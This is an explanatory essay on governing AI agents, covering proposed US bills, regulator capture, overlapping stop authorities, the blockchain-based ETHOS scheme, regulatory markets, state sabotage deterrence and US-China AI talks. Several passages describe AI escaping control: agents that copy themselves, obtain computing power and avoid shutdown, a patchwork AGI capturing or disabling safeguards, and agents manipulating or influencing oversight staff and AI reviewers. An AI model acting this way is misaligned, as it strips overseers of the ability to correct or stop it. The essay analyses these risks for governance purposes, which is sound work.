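Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* calls Warner's AI AGENT Act the first proposed US federal law to deal with agentic AI power. The act aims to protect consumers, for example by banning assistants that secretly work for a large platform at the user's expense. It would also require large platforms to admit competing agents on fair terms. That could stop a platform's own agent from shutting out its rivals, but it wouldn't limit how large an independent agent could become.

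The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, comes closest to giving the government power to stop an AI. It would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", which Carrier Management (2026) describes as a model taking a risky action that its developer didn't intend. Penalties could reach $20 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors. Even if Congress passed the bill, an agent that took over a market as its developer intended would fall outside that definition.

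## Who controls the bodies that enforce the rules

A government that can shut down any AI agent can also shut down the competitors of a company it favours. Whoever runs a monitoring system could ignore a cartel run by a friend. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues accept that their safeguards need some central machinery, but warn that too much of it creates a new weakness. Powerful people or a patchwork AGI could capture the machinery and disable the safeguards, bypass them or turn them into weapons, and so gain the dominance that the safeguards were meant to prevent.

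Tomašev and colleagues want the people in charge to stay "accountable and incorruptible", but don't explain how to achieve this. They do propose several independent bodies with the power to investigate agent markets and intervene, and ways to protect the staff from manipulation and information overload by agents.

Regulators can be captured without bribery, for example when officials hope for jobs in the industry or an agency depends on companies for technical advice. Someone could also break into the systems of a body that oversees AI, or influence its AI reviewers. Even without tampering, these reviewers can drift towards siding with the agents they review, as in the Hugging Face investigation.

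### One public regulator

One argument for a public regulator is that many interacting algorithms could do harm that no single company notices. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) compares algorithms to food. Small amounts of lead in food can slowly damage people's mental health, but no diner could notice the lead in a single meal, so people rely on an agency that tests food and inspects records.

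Critch and Russell want one or more institutions to watch how computing and communications systems interact worldwide, and to assess whether people could still shut them down. Companies might have to report how they use computing power, as they already do for money and controlled substances. *TASRA* leaves open whether the public, government agencies, an international non-profit or a professional body should see the combined results.

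A public regulator can compel companies to comply, and courts and voters can correct it. The regulator could stop an agent within minutes if the law allowed emergency orders, but a full investigation may take years, as the European Commission's case over Google's shopping service did. It also has little power abroad. Critch and Russell warn that rules adopted in only a few places may only determine where harmful algorithms run.

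Their examples of capture are the oil and tobacco industries, which interfered with regulation for years. They think the AI industry could do the same much faster. Dependence on AI would make this worse. A society that relied on AI for its basic needs might be unable to give it up, much as some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else and end up protecting the tree.

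A regulator also needs enough money to check what companies tell it. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a commentary for Project Syndicate, report that the main US federal agency for testing AI has $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. Reading the records of the Hugging Face attack cost about $400,000 in computing credits, so the American agency's whole budget would pay for about 37 such readings.

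### Several authorities with overlapping powers

In polycentric governance, several independent authorities operate in the same field. A bank could freeze an agent's money, a cloud company could cut off its computing power and a registry could revoke its identity, each without the others' approval. The bank could therefore still act against an agent that had taken control of the registry.

How well this protects against capture depends on how many authorities have to agree. Suppose there are five, and someone has an independent 10% chance of capturing each. The table shows the probability that the captured authorities could misuse an emergency stop or block one that people need.

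| Who can order a stop | They could order a harmful stop | They could block a needed stop |
|---|---|---|
| A single regulator | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Only all five together | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority rule is much safer than a single regulator on both counts, but three authorities need time to agree, and a crash can be over in minutes. A sensible compromise would let any one of them order a ten-minute pause and require three to extend it. A captured authority could then cause only brief disruption, provided it couldn't order one pause after another.

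The figures are also based on the assumption that capturing one authority doesn't make the next one easier to capture. That would be wrong if all five used the same AI model to read their logs.

So far, there are few enforcement bodies to capture. Reid and colleagues describe polycentric governance as something companies join voluntarily by adopting shared standards, and find most of the infrastructure immature. They compare the missing identity service for agents to Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free certificates that browsers can check and became almost universal. Nobody has the authority and funding to build an equivalent for agents. If someone built one and it became as widely used, it would again be a single body worth capturing.

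Voluntary membership also leaves gaps, because an agent that learned to copy itself, obtain computing power and avoid shutdown could spread to places where no participating authority could reach it. Reid and colleagues call this rogue replication. They argue that shared monitoring and emergency stops are easier to build now than after large populations of agents have adopted other practices.

### Control by ledger and vote

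A more radical answer is to have no central authority. *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes ETHOS, a system in which a global registry of agents runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger designed so that no single party can alter it. Two of the paper's five authors are affiliated with Gemach DAO, a blockchain organisation.

ETHOS assigns every agent to one of four risk tiers according to its autonomy, the complexity of its decisions, its ability to adapt and its potential impact.

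| Tier | Examples | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Warfare, mass surveillance, manipulation | A ban with severe penalties |
| High | Medical diagnosis, court decisions, financial management | Strict oversight, audits and continuous monitoring |
| Moderate | Customer service, education, workplace tools | Disclosure to users, privacy and bias checks |
| Minimal | Personal assistants, smart devices | Self-certification |

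An agent can move to another risk tier automatically, based on data about its performance and effects on people. But the tiers rate each agent separately. A personal assistant counts as minimal risk even if thousands like it could disrupt a market by all switching phone companies within an hour. Chaffer and colleagues acknowledge that the tiers may be too simple for agents that work in swarms.

Governments, developers, auditors, ethicists and users would vote on decisions such as whether to approve a high-risk agent. Votes could carry more weight if they came from experts in the relevant field or from people with a record of reliable participation. A separate group, the validators, would check the data that enters the ledger. Each validator would deposit tokens, earn a reward for accurate checks and lose tokens for false ones. Programs on the ledger would then carry out penalties, such as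 freezing an agent or revoking its developer's credentials.

Chaffer and colleagues don't discuss vote buying, a serious danger in such systems. In April 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency, used it to get more than two thirds of the votes in a digital-currency project called Beanstalk, and approved a transfer of the project's funds in a vote that took seconds. Control of ETHOS would be harder to buy outright if votes depended on expertise and reputation, but people could still sell their votes or lend their accounts, and someone would have to decide who counts as an expert.

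Bribing the validators could cost almost nothing. Suppose a company wants 101 validators to confirm a false safety record, and the system treats the majority's answer as correct. A validator earns $10 for voting with the majority and loses $100 for voting against it. The company promises $120 to any validator that confirms the record but is outvoted. That validator would net $20, more than the $10 it would earn by voting with the majority. If the majority confirms the record, the company pays nothing.

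| | Most validators confirm | Most validators reject |
|---|---|---|
| A validator that confirms | gains $10 | gains $20, including the bribe |
| A validator that rejects | loses $100 | gains $10 |

Each validator earns more by confirming the record, whatever the others do. If they all confirm it for that reason, nobody is outvoted and the company pays nothing. To make its promise believable, the company only has to set aside $6,000, enough to pay 50 outvoted validators. Banerjee's scheme used the same kind of promise for a better purpose, breaking up cartels.

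Secret ballots would help against bribery, because a briber couldn't check whether validators had voted as agreed. But a system that rewards validators for accurate votes has to know how they voted. ETHOS would probably need someone outside the voting system to review suspicious results, which would bring back some central authority. Chaffer and colleagues present ETHOS as a concept without empirical validation and suggest trying it in a single industry, such as finance.

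| | Who can act | How fast | How someone could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public regulator | Officials, mostly within one country | Minutes for an emergency order, years for a full case | Lobbying, job offers or control of the information it needs |
| Several authorities | Each within its own powers | Quickly alone, more slowly together | Win over enough of them, or compromise a tool they share |
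| ETHOS | Voters, validators and automatic programs | Seconds for automatic penalties, longer for votes | Buy votes or get false data onto the ledger |

For emergencies, having several authorities seems the best of the three options, as long as at least some are public bodies with legal powers. Automatic programs are faster, but they would act just as quickly on a decision from a body that had been captured.

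### Private regulators that compete

Governments could also set the goals and leave enforcement to private companies. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed such "regulatory markets", and Tomašev and colleagues include them among their safeguards. A government might require, for example, that agents exceed their principals' spending limits in at most one purchase in 10,000. It would license auditors and insurers to enforce that requirement, and they would compete for AI companies' business. Competition should reward those that find cheaper or more reliable tests, and private firms can often pay specialists more than a government. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies these firms would oversee.

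The main weakness is that companies choose and pay the auditors who enforce the rules on them. Suppose a new agent is worth $1 million to its developer only if it passes an audit. A strict auditor fails 30% of agents and a lenient one fails 5%, so the developer can expect $700,000 with the strict auditor and $950,000 with the lenient one. The strict auditor would have to charge $250,000 less to win the contract. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities.

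The government can counter this by retesting some agents and revoking the licences of lenient auditors. If leniency earns an auditor an extra $2 million a year and its licence is worth $20 million, the chance of losing the licence must be at least 10% a year to deter it. The government therefore still needs its own skilled testers, and AI companies could try to capture the licensing office instead. The government may also hesitate to revoke the licence of an auditor that certifies 80% of all agents, because doing so would disrupt most of the market.

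Insurers have a better incentive to be strict, since they pay when an agent they approved causes harm. But some insurers have been moving to exclude AI risks, so there may be too few left covering these risks to form a competitive market.

### States that sabotage one another

None of these bodies could easily restrain a powerful state that wanted to dominate others through AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the state's rivals would restrain it by sabotage, and calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

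Suppose state A tries to build a superintelligence before state B. If A succeeds and keeps control, it may be able to dominate B. If A loses control, the AI may threaten both. B is in danger either way, so it has a strong reason to stop the project early. It could begin with spying, then have insiders or hackers secretly sabotage A's training runs, then openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort use missiles. A can foresee this, so it has less reason to start.

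Hendrycks and colleagues believe this already describes the relationship between the AI superpowers, without any treaty. They reject a voluntary moratorium because states couldn't verify it. They also reject a single government project to build superintelligence, because rivals would see it by satellite and prepare to attack it.

They consider the objection that A could bury its data centres. They estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They also argue that spies and hackers could still get in, and that B could sabotage the project during construction.

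A sabotage attack might also start a war. If the power failed around a data centre, A might think that B was attacking its whole power grid. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to prefer cyberattacks to missiles, build large data centres far from cities, and make clear in advance which steps they would take and in what order. These measures would reduce the danger, but leaders in a crisis may not believe what a rival said years earlier.

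Dangerous projects are also hard to tell apart from ordinary AI services. Suppose A has 200 large data centres, two of which house dangerous projects, and B's spies judge each centre correctly 90% of the time. The spies would flag about 22 centres as dangerous, and about 20 of those would be harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. They suggest that an AI inspector might examine secret code and report only whether it broke the rules, though they call this idea speculative.

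Their replies are weaker on timing. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack that has already happened, but B would have to attack based on a forecast. It might attack too early and destroy something harmless, or wait so long that A could already defend itself. An attack might also only delay A if copies of the model survived elsewhere. A patchwork AGI might run on thousands of computers in both countries, leaving no single project to sabotage.

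This arrangement has no central body to capture, but each state decides for itself what counts as a threat. A superpower could call a rival's commercial data centre a threat just to hold back the rival's economy. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest joint verification and shared off-switches, which would make such abuse harder. They don't intend the standoff to last for decades.

### What governments have agreed

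States could also enter a conflict that none of them wanted. Besides the escalating cyberattacks described earlier, SIPRI's researchers imagine agents that run a laboratory together releasing a dangerous pathogen after misunderstanding one another about a biosafety procedure. Agents in government services could leak citizens' data. Attackers could spread computer viruses or disinformation through the connections between agents, which would also make it hard to predict how far the damage would extend.

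The essay doesn't estimate how likely these scenarios are. SIPRI's researchers suggest that the International Telecommunication Union (a UN agency), the network of national AI safety institutes or the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) could help coordinate joint tests of different companies' agents.

The most important new arrangement is between the United States and China. Their presidents met in Washington in September 2026. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but the two governments announced regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) reported that the talks would take place by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which describe the purpose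 of the talks as an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

The US-China alert channel was still under development in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but EconoTimes also mentions the plan to share testing methods.

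None of these public statements mentions interactions between agents. The channel is for serious incidents involving each country's own models, which could include an attack by a group of agents, such as the one on Hugging Face. It is less clear whether the channel would cover an accident between an American and a Chinese agent when both worked as designed, as the agents that spoiled the vaccines did. Each government might see only its own half of the exchange and conclude that it had nothing to report.

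The US and Chinese governments may not learn of their own companies' incidents. Lee and Hedlin point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that the White House accord doesn't either. China has broader powers over its companies, but divides oversight among several agencies and has no central body for AI safety.

Agents have received more attention in scientific cooperation. Reid and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 countries, recognises that interactions between agents add further risks. The Singapore Consensus advises testing agents together, but neither document is binding. The Council of Europe's convention on AI binds the countries that ratify it, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has no specific rules for how agents interact.

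Tomašev and colleagues want international agreements so that misaligned agents have no safe haven and every agent market meets basic safety standards. Governments would have to agree on inspections and on who may stop an agent that operates in several countries. The US–China channel could start with a much smaller agreement to define an incident to include harm caused by agents from both countries, and to preserve the logs on each side until investigators have compared them.
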